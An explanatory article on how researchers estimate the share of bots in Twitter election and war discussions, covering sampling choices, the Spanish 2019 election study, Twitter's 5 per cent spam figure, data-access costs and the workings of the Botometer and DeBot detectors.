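# Measuring bots in election and war discussions on Twitter, and what the estimates show

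## What a bot is and what a bot count is used to claim

A Twitter bot is an account whose posts come wholly or largely from software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, journalists and officials have often described political discussions on Twitter by their bot share, the percentage of accounts or tweets that they attribute to bots. Such figures exist for elections in the United States, Ecuador and Spain, and for the discussion of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All of them are estimates, because no complete register of bots exists. Studies have to infer from public data which accounts are bots, usually with a detector, a program that scores each account on how bot-like it looks.

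### Twitter in brief

Twitter, which its owner Elon Musk renamed X in 2023, carries short public messages called tweets. People follow the accounts whose tweets they want to receive. When someone retweets a message, it goes to their own followers, so it can reach people who don't follow its author. A hashtag is a word or phrase preceded by a # sign. It links tweets on one subject by people who may not know one another, and researchers use hashtags as search terms to collect tweets from a discussion.

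The site also shows lists of trending topics. According to X's help pages, an algorithm picks subjects that are popular now rather than ones that have been popular for a while, and by default it tailors the list to a person's location, interests and the accounts they follow. People can see a hashtag on the list even if they follow none of the accounts that used it. Anyone with many automated accounts therefore has a reason to produce a sudden burst of tweets. According to its *Trends Recommendations* page, X filters out bots, newly created accounts and accounts with few followers, among other things.

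Twitter also attracted bots because it let outside programs read and post tweets through a public interface, and encouraged developers to use it. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, trace the spread of automated accounts on the site to that openness. Researchers could use the same interface to collect data. Facebook's interface gave them too little data to study bots there, which is why virtually all bot counts of the period concern Twitter.

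### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

Many bots are harmless and openly automated. X's *About automated account labels* lists accounts that help people find vaccine appointments and accounts that give early warning of disasters, and *Tweets as impact indicators* (2014) describes bots that tweet links to new scientific preprints. X's current developer rules require automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label and name their operator, and forbid bots to impersonate people. Detectors rely on signs of automation and may well flag an earthquake alert account as readily as a covert propaganda account, so a bot share is a poor measure of deception.

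A social bot is a bot that poses as an ordinary person, and most of the political worry is about this type. Gorwa and Guilbeault give as one of the first political cases the 2010 special election in Massachusetts, in which a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against one of the candidates. A year later, when Russian activists used Twitter to organise and to discuss an election, bots flooded their hashtags to drown out the discussion.

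A troll account is run by a person under a false or hidden identity, often for pay or for a political organisation. The Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which had links to the Russian government, reportedly housed hundreds of paid writers who posted under invented profiles. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told the US Senate's intelligence committee that by September 2018 the company had suspended 3,843 accounts it believed belonged to the agency (*Testimony of Jack Dorsey*, 2018). Some of the agency's later accounts posed as Americans from both ends of the political spectrum. Gorwa and Guilbeault note evidence, of varying strength, of similar work by government employees or their proxies in other countries, including Ecuador.

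In everyday speech, people often use "troll" and "bot" interchangeably. Coverage of the 2016 US election called the same accounts "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots", and some Polish speakers treat the words as synonyms without implying automation. The difference matters for bot counts because an accurate detector won't flag an account run by a paid human writer. A low bot share is therefore compatible with a large troll operation.

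Some accounts are only partly automated, and the literature often calls these cyborgs. One example is a news organisation's account that tweets headlines automatically, with an editor stepping in now and then. In the 2017 British general election, some users let software post political messages from their real profiles. Nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a cyborg or a bot. A 2012 study by Chu and colleagues, cited in *Tweets as impact indicators*, classed 10.5 per cent of Twitter accounts as bots and a further 36.2 per cent as cyborgs. Counting the cyborgs as bots would raise the bot share from about a tenth to nearly half.

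Coordinated accounts act together to a plan, whether people or software run them. In 2017 thousands of accounts, including those of Forbes and BBC America, posted political messages at the same time. According to Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, attackers had probably broken into Twitter Counter, an outside application that all these users had allowed to post for them. The accounts were genuine the day before and again afterwards. Rodič (2025), in *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, reports that the European Digital Media Observatory found many pro-Russian profiles in Europe that were silent before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and extremely active right after. The observatory took them for purpose-built bots or a coordinated effort by an interested party, but it is impossible to tell which from activity dates alone. Detectors that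 examine accounts one at a time also miss coordination. Yang and Menczer, in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), point out that each account in such a group can look normal by itself, so the group can be detected only by its accounts' similarity.

Tools and institutions differ in which accounts they count. Botometer, the detector that Yang and Menczer's group built, defines a bot as any account that software controls at least in part. Bot Sentinel, a rival, also covers people who deceive or harass others. Twitter's published figure, about 5 per cent of its daily users, referred to "false or spam accounts". Two counts of the same discussion can therefore differ even if neither contains an error.

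### How the counting began

The early cases in Massachusetts and Russia were discoveries of particular campaigns. Platform-wide percentages arose because investors wanted to know how many of Twitter's users were real. In 2014 the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that bots made up between 5 and 8.5 per cent of its user base. Once researchers had detectors that could score thousands of accounts automatically, they could estimate the same kind of percentage for a political discussion, and they did so for the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election, both in 2016.

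Bessi and Ferrara (2016) published an early and much-cited estimate in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*. Between 16 September and 21 October 2016 they collected 20.7 million tweets by about 2.8 million accounts, using 23 hashtags and keywords tied to the candidates and the debates. Limits on Twitter's interface kept them from scoring every account, so they ran BotOrNot, the forerunner of Botometer, on the 50,000 most active. These were under 2 per cent of the accounts but had written about 60 per cent of the tweets. Bessi and Ferrara counted as bots the 7,183 accounts that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which had posted 2.3 million tweets. They extended these proportions to the whole dataset and estimated that roughly 400,000 bots, or 15 per cent of the accounts, had posted 3.8 million tweets, or 19 per cent of the total, which they describe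 in the abstract as "about one-fifth of the entire conversation".

Only part of that fifth, the 2.3 million tweets that make up 11 per cent of the dataset, came from accounts that the detector had examined. The rest depends on the doubtful assumption that the 2.7 million quieter accounts contained bots in the same proportion as the busiest 50,000. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), an analysis of every tweet from a single day, found bot-like scores more common among accounts with over 1,000 posts. If the same held in 2016, both of Bessi and Ferrara's percentages are too high, even if the detector judged all 50,000 accounts correctly.

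### Accounts, tweets and views

A bot share can be a percentage of accounts, tweets or views (which Twitter calls impressions). A share of accounts gives the same weight to someone who tweeted once as to a program that tweeted a thousand times. A share of tweets weights each account by how much it posts. A share of views weights each tweet by how often it appeared on somebody's screen.

The results can differ widely. Suppose 100 accounts write 1,000 tweets about an election. Ten of the accounts are bots, and they write 400 of the tweets. Each bot tweet gets 5 views, and each of the other 600 tweets gets 50. Bots then make up 10 per cent of the accounts, 40 per cent of the tweets and about 6 per cent of the views, and a newspaper could report any of these figures without miscalculating.

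The same gap between accounts and tweets appears in real data. Rodič cites a 2018 study by Shao and colleagues in which bots made up 6 per cent of a sample of accounts that shared articles from low-credibility websites, but sent 31 per cent of the tweets linking to those articles. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) reports a smaller gap for cancer misinformation, with bots making up 48.5 per cent of users and 59.1 per cent of activity. Bots generally post more than people do, so their share of tweets tends to be the larger and more striking figure.

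Data on views are much harder to get, because Twitter did not share them with outsiders for most of the period in which researchers were counting bots. A rare exception was the company's own review of the 2016 election, which found 50,258 automated accounts with links to Russia that had tweeted about the election between 1 September and 15 November. Dorsey told the Senate that these were 0.016 per cent of all accounts on Twitter, that they had written 1 per cent of all election tweets, and that their tweets drew significantly fewer views than that volume would suggest. Twitter's 1 per cent does not contradict Bessi and Ferrara's 19 per cent, because the company counted only automated accounts that it could tie to Russia, while Bessi and Ferrara counted automation from anywhere.

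### Presence, reach and effect

People use bot shares to support three increasingly strong claims: that bots were present in a discussion, that people saw the bots' posts, and that those posts changed what people believe, feel or do. A bot share is direct evidence for only the first, and only if the detector's labels are accurate.

A claim about bots' reach needs evidence about their audience, because a bot with no followers can tweet all day without anyone seeing it. During the 2016 debates, according to Bessi and Ferrara, human accounts produced up to 60,000 to 80,000 tweets an hour while bots peaked at about 10,000, so bots' share of the discussion was smaller when the most people were taking part. Exposure also varies between users in ways that an average doesn't show. Yang and Menczer found more automation in talk about cryptocurrencies than in talk about cats, and they conclude that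 whether the overall figure is 5 or 20 per cent makes little difference to any given user, whose experience depends on which accounts and topics they follow. Even a view count is imperfect evidence, because automated accounts can generate views, likes and shares.

Measuring the effect of bot posts requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. People choose whom to follow, so those who see a bot praise a candidate may well have supported that candidate already. Agreement between bots and their audience is therefore weak evidence of an effect, and researchers need experiments or surveys that compare exposed and unexposed people.

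Writers on the subject often go straight from the first claim to the third. Bessi and Ferrara's abstract moves from the one-fifth estimate to the warning that bots can "potentially alter public opinion". As a proxy for influence, they used the bots' position in the network of accounts, which records who interacts with whom but not what any reader came to think. The publicity went further. UIC Today's *UIC journal shows 'bots' sway political discourse, could impact election* put influence in the headline and quoted Ferrara as saying that bots "could threaten the very integrity of the 2016 U.S. presidential election". In 2025 Rodič listed the same estimate, rounded to 20 per cent, among examples of election interference and concluded that bots are probably the most powerful technological tool for manipulating public opinion, although the count was no better evidence of persuasion than it had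 been in 2016.

In *BOTTER*, Pastor-Galindo, Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez (2021) complain that studies detect bots and compare them with people but lack clear methods for inferring the bots' real impact. Their own analysis of the weeks before Spain's 2019 general election also concerns the network rather than voters. They found that bots altered the pattern of retweeting without a significant impact, and that partly automated accounts looked more threatening than fully automated ones.

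Producing a bot share and drawing a conclusion from it takes five steps, and an error at any step can affect the conclusion. Researchers first choose the hashtags, dates and accounts to examine. Second, they run a detector to score those accounts. Third, they turn the scores into a share by picking a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot, and allowing for the detector's mistakes. Fourth, they check a sample of the labels against other evidence about who or what runs the accounts. Only then can they judge whether the share is evidence of presence, reach or effect.

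## Choosing which accounts and tweets to count

According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), a critique of the field, researchers who count bots in political discussions typically collect every tweet that contains certain hashtags or keywords, or every follower of certain accounts. The resulting bot share describes that collection, and it applies to the wider election debate only as far as the collection matches the debate. Two sensible ways of choosing tweets or accounts can give different bot shares, even with a perfect detector.

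### Hashtags, keywords and candidates

Searching for slogan hashtags mainly finds people who are campaigning. Bessi and Ferrara's 23 search terms for the 2016 US election, many of which appear in *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion* (2017), included #trump2016, #neverhillary, #imwithher and #nevertrump. Someone who tweeted "I can't stand either of them" matched none of these. A campaign's bots have to use a slogan to make it trend, so the search catches most of them but only the more committed part of the public, which tends to raise the measured bot share. Searches for war slogans such as #IStandWithUkraine have the same problem.

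Some collections cover a single campaign, such as the one around *MacronLeaks*, the hashtag for documents leaked from Emmanuel Macron's team just before the 2017 French presidential vote. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of published estimates, quotes a study that classed 18,324 of the 99,378 accounts involved (about 18 per cent) as social bots. This figure covers only accounts involved in that campaign, so it doesn't measure the share of bots in French political discussion in general.

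The choice of hashtags can also be circular. *Life never matters in the DEMOCRATS MIND* (2018) collected over seven million tweets with nine hashtags and keywords after the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The terms came partly from Twitter's trending topics and partly from reports by two tracking services, Hamilton 68 and Botcheck.me, that bots were using them. This makes sense for a study of bots' tactics, which the paper was, but the sample would be useless for estimating bots' share of the discussion.

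Broader searches bring in tweets on other subjects. For the 2018 US midterm elections, *Bot Electioneering Volume* (2019) started from a few hashtags, including #2018midterms, #maga and #bluewave, and repeatedly added others that appeared in the same tweets. After reaching 110, it removed six by hand as irrelevant and added one for each state's Senate race. A list that grows this way picks up new slogans quickly but can drift off the subject. *For Whom the Bell Trolls* (2018) used hashtags about Brexit and about topics that experts expected to influence opinion on it. Annotators judged only 38.94 per cent of the collected tweets from known troll accounts to be directly about Brexit. *Brexit and bots* (2021) used the single keyword "Brexit" for the 2019 British general election, which left out tweets about issues such as hospitals or taxes unless they also mentioned Brexit.

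Researchers can also search for candidates by name. Pacheco (2023), in *Bots, Elections, and Controversies*, tracked 14 presidential candidates in Brazil from August 2018, and 13 candidates and 27 parties from the 2022 campaign until March 2023. Pacheco changed the search terms as little as possible, because frequent updates would tailor the dataset to whatever was trending. With stable terms, a rise in the bot share is less likely to come from a change in the search.

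The bot share among a politician's followers may be very different from the share among accounts discussing that politician. Follower lists include people who read but never post, as well as fake followers, which are bots bought to make an account look popular.

### Sampling accounts or tweets

For years Twitter gave developers a free live stream of about 1 per cent of public tweets, and many studies drew their accounts from it. This sample favours accounts that tweet often. If each tweet has a 1 per cent chance of selection, an account that tweets once has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, while one that tweets 100 times has a 63 per cent chance. Bots that tweet a lot are therefore overrepresented among the sampled accounts. Varol adds that the stream was not a true random sample, because Twitter selected tweets by their ID numbers.

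Echeverria and Zhou avoided this in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of 'Star Wars' botnet in Twitter* (2017) by sampling accounts directly. Every account had a numerical ID, so in early 2015 they picked 1 per cent of possible IDs up to 2³² at random, looked up which ones existed, and kept the 6 million accounts whose interface language was English. An account's chance of selection didn't depend on how much it tweeted. While studying where these accounts tweeted from, they happened to find a large network of bots that posted quotations from *Star Wars* and would not have turned up in a search for political hashtags.

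Filters for language and activity narrow the population further. The best-known estimate for Twitter as a whole, that 9 to 15 per cent of accounts are bots, comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) by Varol, Ferrara and colleagues. They examined 14 million accounts that tweeted mainly in English, had posted over 200 tweets, and had posted over 90 in the previous three months, or about one a day. The estimate therefore excludes people who rarely tweet or who tweet mainly in other languages. In written questions to Twitter in January 2018, a US senator cited outside researchers for the claim that as many as 15 per cent of accounts, "or 48 million", were bots. Forty-eight million is 15 per cent of 320 million, roughly the number of people who then used Twitter each month, so someone seems to have applied the upper estimate for active English-language accounts to all users.

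Researchers often filter tweets by language because they can't filter by country. *Just Another Day on Twitter* found a geographical tag on only 0.5 per cent of tweets. But a Spanish-language filter, for example, can't separate voters in Spain from users in Ecuador.

### The time window

In Pacheco's Brazilian data, accounts with a bot score above 0.5 usually made up 15 to 20 per cent of those active on a given day, but their share exceeded 50 per cent on some days during the pandemic and after the 2022 election. A study of one such day could report a majority of bots that a study of the whole period would not find.

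Longer windows can inflate the share of bots, because accounts come and go. More than three thousand accounts joined the Brazilian discussion for the first time each day, and Pacheco suggests that some may have been bots replacing others that Twitter had suspended. If an operator runs 100 bots and replaces them all every month, a list of every account seen in a year contains 1,200 bots, even though only 100 are active on any one day. A person who keeps the same account all year appears on the list once.

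A comparison group helps with both problems. *Bot Electioneering Volume* plots the average bot score of election tweets alongside the average for a random sample of tweets from the same days. If both averages are high, the cause is Twitter in general or the detector, not the election.

### Spain's general election of November 2019

In *Spotting political social bots in Twitter*, Pastor-Galindo, Zago and colleagues (2020) studied the five weeks before Spain voted on 10 November 2019. Their first list of hashtags contained the names, abbreviations and campaign slogans of the five main parties. During the campaign they added hashtags for events as they began to trend, including riots in Catalonia, the exhumation of the dictator Francisco Franco, and a television appearance by Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right party VOX. The final list had 46 hashtags. From 4 October to 11 November they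 queried Twitter's standard search interface, which did not guarantee complete results. To fill some of the gaps, they added any tweets from the period that the collected tweets referred to.

The dataset contained 5,826,655 tweets by 783,185 accounts, and almost 88 per cent of the tweets were retweets. The researchers used Botometer to class 40,098 accounts, or 5.12 per cent, as social bots. These accounts had posted 178,502 of the tweets, or 3 per cent.

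The share of accounts labelled as bots is close to 5 per cent because Pastor-Galindo and colleagues counted the 5 per cent of accounts with the highest bot scores as bots. If every account had belonged to a real person, the same rule would still have labelled about 39,000 of them bots. *Brexit and bots* used a similar rule to label the top 7 per cent. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues describe their choice as conservative and believe the real number of bots was significantly higher, but a percentile rule provides no evidence that the real number was higher or lower.

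The share of tweets is more informative, because the rule did not determine it. The highest-scoring accounts averaged 4.45 tweets each in the dataset, against about 7.3 for the accounts labelled human, whereas in most studies bots post more than people. These averages count only tweets that the search caught, however, so an account with four election tweets may have posted thousands on other subjects.

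The estimated share of bots also depends on which accounts are included in the total. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues labelled 144,856 accounts "uncertain" and excluded them when comparing bots with people, but kept them in the total when calculating the 5.12 per cent. Without them, bots make up 6.3 per cent of the accounts and 3.9 per cent of the tweets.

The choice of hashtags also affects the study's findings about bots' behaviour. An account entered the data mostly by using a listed hashtag, and the list included hashtags for major national events, including Abascal's television appearance, so people would also have entered the data in large numbers on the days of those events. Over 500 bots that the researchers linked to VOX first appeared in the data on the day Abascal was on television, and the paper concludes that social bots "had a fixation on targeting major national events". To show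 a fixation, the study would have to find that bots' activity rose more than people's did.

### Deleted and suspended accounts

Only 0.68 per cent of the Spanish accounts had no score because they were gone, empty or private. This share can be much larger when researchers score accounts long after collecting the tweets, because Twitter suspends some accounts in the meantime and owners delete others.

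Using archived tweets from the public stream, Varol estimated bot shares from 8.6 to about 20 per cent, depending only on how accounts that had since disappeared were treated. Over the previous year, 11.3 per cent of the accounts had disappeared. Among those that remained, 8.6 per cent looked like bots. That is probably too low, because some of the missing accounts were bots that Twitter had caught. If all the missing accounts were bots, the share would be 11.3 per cent plus 8.6 per cent of the remaining 88.7, or about 19 per cent, which Varol gives as about 20. That is probably too high, because people close their accounts too. Varol also scored every account on the profile data stored with its tweets at the time, and got 16.5 per cent.

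The missing accounts are not a random selection. *Down the bot hole* (2020) compared 38,000 suspended accounts with 22,700 verified ones, whose identity Twitter had checked. About 80 per cent of the verified accounts had a bot score below 0.15, while more than half of the suspended ones scored above 0.15. But Twitter suspends some accounts for reasons unrelated to automation, so researchers cannot safely count every suspended account as a bot. In *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) names the general problem that data still available differ from data that have disappeared.

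Some bots delete their own tweets to avoid notice. In Turkey, networks of bots push a phrase onto the trending list and remove the tweets before the public sees the trend. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that on 19 May 2022, 1,666 bots deleted their tweets within the same minute. A later search for the phrase would have found people reacting to the trend but none of the bots that started it, so the researchers had to collect tweets live. Troll accounts pose a similar problem after a takedown. *For Whom the Bell Trolls* could study the trolls in the Brexit discussion only because its researchers had been archiving tweets since August 2015.

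Accounts that survive can also mislead, because a detector may score them on what they did after the event. The standard version of Botometer looked up an account's recent activity at the time of the query. Varol notes that companies buy and sell old accounts for use in new campaigns, so an account scored in 2021 for a study of a 2019 election may have a different user by then. The study could count a person's 2019 account as a bot, or miss a bot that has since gone quiet. A lighter version, BotometerLite, needs only the profile data that come with each tweet, so it can score accounts as they were when they tweeted. But Pacheco points out that two consecutive tweets from one account can produce different scores if its profile changed in between.

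### The dispute over Twitter's 5 per cent

The argument between Elon Musk and Twitter in 2022 was largely about which accounts to use as the denominator when calculating the share of bots. Musk announced a 9.2 per cent stake in the company on 4 April and then offered to buy all of it. He later refused to complete the purchase, saying that Twitter had misled investors about bots, and Twitter sued him. He bought the company on 27 October.

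Twitter had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that false or spam accounts represented "fewer than 5% of our mDAU", or monetizable daily active users. This measure, which Twitter introduced in 2019, counts people who use the service on a given day and can be shown advertisements (Fortune 2019). According to Techdirt's *Twitter Whistleblowing Report Actually Seems To Confirm Twitter's Legal Argument*, Twitter first excluded the accounts it had recognised as spam. Its staff then checked 100 of the remaining accounts a day, about 9,000 a quarter, to see how many were spam. The figure is therefore an estimate of the share of spam among the accounts left after Twitter's filtering, not a count of all the bots on the site.

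A sample of 9,000 is large enough for this purpose, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The reviewers' judgement is the weaker part of the method. Twitter admitted in its filing that it had "applied significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

Musk spoke as if the figure covered all of Twitter. Peiter Zatko, the company's former head of security, gave him some support, saying in a whistleblower complaint that many millions of active accounts fell outside mDAU and were part of an ordinary user's experience. Zatko also reported asking the head of site integrity how many spam bots there were and being told "we don't really know". Techdirt, which sided with Twitter, replied that the complaint confirmed the company's position, since Twitter had only ever made a claim about mDAU. Techdirt is right about the filing, but Zatko is right that users can't learn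 from it how many of the accounts they come across are bots.

Varol's analysis explains why bots can be a small share of daily users but a much larger share of the accounts in a discussion. Many daily users log in only to read, so they count in mDAU but never appear in a collection of tweets. If 50 of 1,000 daily users are bots, and all the bots tweet but only 200 of the people do, bots are 5 per cent of the users and 20 per cent of those who tweet. In *Just Another Day on Twitter*, nearly 20 per cent of the 40 million accounts active on one day had bot scores above 0.5. That figure is higher than Twitter's 5 per cent partly because Twitter counted only false or spam accounts.

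As Twitter's owner, Musk polled users on whether to reinstate Donald Trump's account, which passed by 51.8 to 48.2 per cent, and on whether he should resign as chief executive, which passed by 57.5 to 42.5. Twitter did not publish who voted, so *BotPercent* (2023) examined the accounts that had liked, retweeted or commented on the polls. It estimated that 8 to 14 per cent of them were bots and concluded that bots could have changed both outcomes. Its estimates support this only for the first poll. Even if bots cast 14 per cent of the votes in the second and all voted for Musk to resign, human votes would still have favoured his resignation by 43.5 to 42.5 per cent of the total. Nobody outside the company knows whether the accounts that reacted to a poll resemble the accounts that voted in it.

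### Getting data since 2023

Nearly all the studies above relied on free or cheap access that no longer exists. Since 2023, most developers have had to pay to retrieve data (Palet, *X (Twitter) API Pricing Explained*). For a time, they chose between plans at $200 and $5,000 a month. In April 2026, X switched to charging for each item (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In July, X listed prices of half a cent per post and one cent per user profile or follower, and Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data, found them unchanged in October. X caps pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts a month and requires an enterprise contract for more.

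At these prices, the tweets in the Spanish study would cost about $29,000 and take two months to download, and the account profiles would add nearly $8,000. Scoring the accounts could cost far more, because a detector that uses 100 recent tweets from each of the 783,185 accounts would need 78 million tweets. Those would cost about $390,000 and take more than two years to download under the cap. The follower list of a politician with a million followers would cost $10,000.

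Researchers can also seek data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It requires large platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly accessible data for research on risks to society in the EU. Those risks include effects on elections, so a study of a Spanish election fits the law more easily than one of an Ecuadorian election. A separate procedure lets vetted researchers request internal data, which might include the view counts that most bot studies lack. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the rules for these requests in July 2025. The first requests were only getting under way in May 2026, when officials met the platforms to prepare for them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*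 (2026).

X has been slow to comply. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists these failures as defining eligibility too narrowly, handling applications poorly, setting low limits on data, and banning researchers by contract from collecting data themselves. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case (ABC News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

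X has promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process applications faster, and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape (copy data directly from the site's pages), according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes, and an independent audit will follow. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit. As of December 2026, researchers in Europe can apply for free access but can't yet count on getting it, and most researchers elsewhere have to pay.

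Free access would not bring back deleted accounts. Bekavac and Palmieri recorded the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research interfaces. Within weeks, 17.7 to 23.3 per cent of the TikTok posts were unavailable, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate for political posts was roughly twice as high. X has made no commitment to supply removed posts, so researchers counting bots in an election still have to collect the tweets as it happens.

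## How detectors decide that an account is a bot

Detectors use different signs to infer that software runs an account. Botometer, which Pastor-Galindo and colleagues used for Spain's election, compares an account with thousands already labelled as bots or people. DeBot, which researchers applied to Ecuador's elections, needs no labels and looks for accounts that act at the same times. Simpler tools apply a single rule, such as a limit on tweets per day. Two detectors can therefore flag different accounts in the same discussion.

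### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer comes from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. It was answering about a quarter of a million queries a day when Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) published *Botometer 101*, a tutorial for social scientists. For each account, the program takes the 200 latest tweets, along with tweets by others that mention the account, and converts them into more than 1,000 numbers called features. These fall into six classes:

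| Class | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| Profile | length of the screen name, age of the account, whether it has a default picture |
| Friends | follower numbers of connected accounts |
| Network | patterns of retweets and mentions |
| Timing | how much the gaps between tweets vary |
| Content and language | numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives, variety of words |
| Sentiment | how happy or excited the wording is |

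A machine-learning model called a random forest turns the features into a bot score. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might check whether the account is less than a month old, then whether its tweets come at regular intervals, and then classify it as a bot or a human. If 70 of 100 trees classify the account as a bot, the score is 0.7. During training, a program searches for the questions that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled people.

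An account with a score of 0.7 is more bot-like than one with 0.3, but that doesn't mean it has a 70 per cent chance of being a bot. So many users read the scores as probabilities that the developers changed the website's display to a scale from 0 to 5.

### The labelled accounts

The training labels largely determine what counts as bot-like. Yang and colleagues list 14 training sets, with about 37,600 bots and 26,400 people in all. In some sets, human annotators labeled each account. In others, the label depends on where the accounts came from, so fake followers bought from a vendor count as bots and celebrities count as people.

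Nearly half of the bots in Botometer's training data, 17,882, come from a single set of spam accounts. The two sets of political bots contain only 567. Researchers who run Botometer on an election discussion are therefore using a program that was trained to recognize bots largely from examples of spammers, fake followers and accounts that promote stocks.

Some labels are wrong or out of date. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) examined 332 accounts that were labeled "human" but that a new version of Botometer scored as likely bots. They inspected 50 by hand and found that most no longer fitted the label, because they had been inactive for years, now sent spam, or were controlled by outside applications. Three-quarters of the 332 came from one old dataset, which the team then dropped. Other errors are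 harder to remove, because even experienced researchers can't tell whether some accounts are bots or humans.

### The ensemble of 2020

Until 2020, Botometer used one random forest to detect all types of bots. It worked well on bots like those in its training data but poorly on others. When Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues trained a forest on one dataset and tested it on another, people still got low bot scores, but so did many of the bots. People behave much the same across datasets, but each type of bot differs from them in its own way. For example, old-fashioned spambots use many adjectives to praise products, and fake followers follow far more accounts than follow them.

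The team's solution was an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose results the program combines. One general classifier learns from all the bots and people. Alongside it are specialists, each of which learns to tell one type of bot from people. The version that went online has six types:

- fake followers
- spammers
- self-declared bots
- "astroturf" bots, which are hyperactive political accounts that help one another gain followers or systematically delete their tweets
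- financial bots
- others

Botometer then reports the most confident result. Suppose the general classifier gives an account 0.3, which amounts to a confidence of 0.7 that it is human. If the highest specialist score is 0.85, from the fake-follower classifier, Botometer reports 0.85. If no specialist score exceeds 0.7, it reports the general classifier's 0.3. A small rise in one specialist's score, from 0.69 to 0.71, can therefore raise the reported score from 0.3 to 0.71. This rule pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale.

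In tests on six datasets, average sensitivity, the fraction of bots the detector flags, rose from 42 per cent with the old version to 84 per cent with the ensemble. Average precision, the fraction of flagged accounts that are bots, rose from 52 to 64 per cent. More than a third of the flagged accounts were still people, even though bots made up at least 44 per cent of the accounts in five of the six datasets. Precision is lower where bots are rarer, as they probably are in most political discussions. Two of the datasets also shared some bots with the training data, which made the test slightly too easy.

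People usually quote an AUC of 0.99 for the 2020 version. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues added most of the difficult test datasets to their training data, then repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the labelled accounts and tested on the remaining fifth. The 0.99 therefore applies to accounts that resemble the training sets, and the 84 and 64 per cent are better guides to performance on unfamiliar ones.

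### Language and the complete automation probability

Botometer's content and sentiment features work only for English, so it provides a second, "universal" score without them for accounts in other languages. Researchers need the universal score to study Ecuador and most of the discussion of the war in Ukrainian or Russian. The two scores come from different classifiers, and Yang and colleagues warn against mixing them. In their demonstration, they excluded accounts that didn't tweet in English.

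Botometer also gives a complete automation probability (CAP), the estimated share of bots among all accounts that score at least as high as the one in question. In the tutorial's example, an account with a score of 0.96 has a CAP of 90 per cent, so an estimated 90 per cent of accounts scoring 0.96 or higher are bots. Because this account has the lowest score in that group, its own chance of being a bot is probably below 90 per cent.

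The tutorial describes the remaining 10 per cent as "a false positive rate of 10%". That term usually means the share of people whom a detector wrongly flags as bots, but here it means the share of flagged accounts that belong to people. If a study flags 1,000 accounts at this level, about 100 of them belong to people, however many people took part in the discussion.

Botometer calculates the CAP by combining the score with a prior, an assumption about how common bots are on Twitter as a whole. Yang and colleagues don't give the prior's value, but it can make a large difference. Suppose that 60 per cent of bots and 1 per cent of people score above some level. If 15 per cent of 10,000 accounts are bots, 900 bots and 85 people score above it, so 91 per cent of the high scorers are bots. If only 5 per cent are bots, 300 bots and 95 people score above it, and the share falls to 76 per cent. A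 CAP is therefore too high for any discussion in which bots are rarer than the prior assumes.

### What its authors advise, and whether it still works

Yang and colleagues advise researchers to score accounts with Botometer right after collecting the tweets, because scores can change. The score of one account they followed for over a year fluctuated the whole time. They prefer comparing the scores of whole groups, such as accounts that tweet about an election and a suitable baseline, to judging single accounts. Researchers who need a threshold should ideally choose it by labelling some of the accounts in their own study by hand. Results from different versions of Botometer are usually not comparable, so an apparent rise in bots between two elections may only reflect an upgrade to the tool. Yang and colleagues also ask people not to use Botometer to call their opponents bots.

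Botometer has largely stopped working for new data. In 2022, a researcher with one access key could score up to 43,200 accounts a day. At X's 2026 prices, the 200 tweets needed for each account cost a dollar, and the cap on posts would limit a researcher to 15,000 accounts a month. The public website has been an archive since 2023. It returns scores that the team calculated from data collected before June of that year, and it can't score accounts created since.

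### DeBot and synchronised accounts

*DeBot* (2016), by Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen at the University of New Mexico, presents a system for finding groups of synchronized Twitter accounts as they operate. It is based on the observation that people don't stay synchronized with one another for long. One account the researchers studied sent bursts of tweets about half a second apart, all copied from Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and at least fifty others did the same in sync with it.

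STC.UNM's patent *System and methods for detecting bots real-time* describes DeBot's four stages. DeBot first spends two hours collecting tweets that contain chosen keywords, and turns each account's activity into a signal, which lists the number of actions the account took each second. Almost all the numbers are zero. DeBot discards accounts with only one action.

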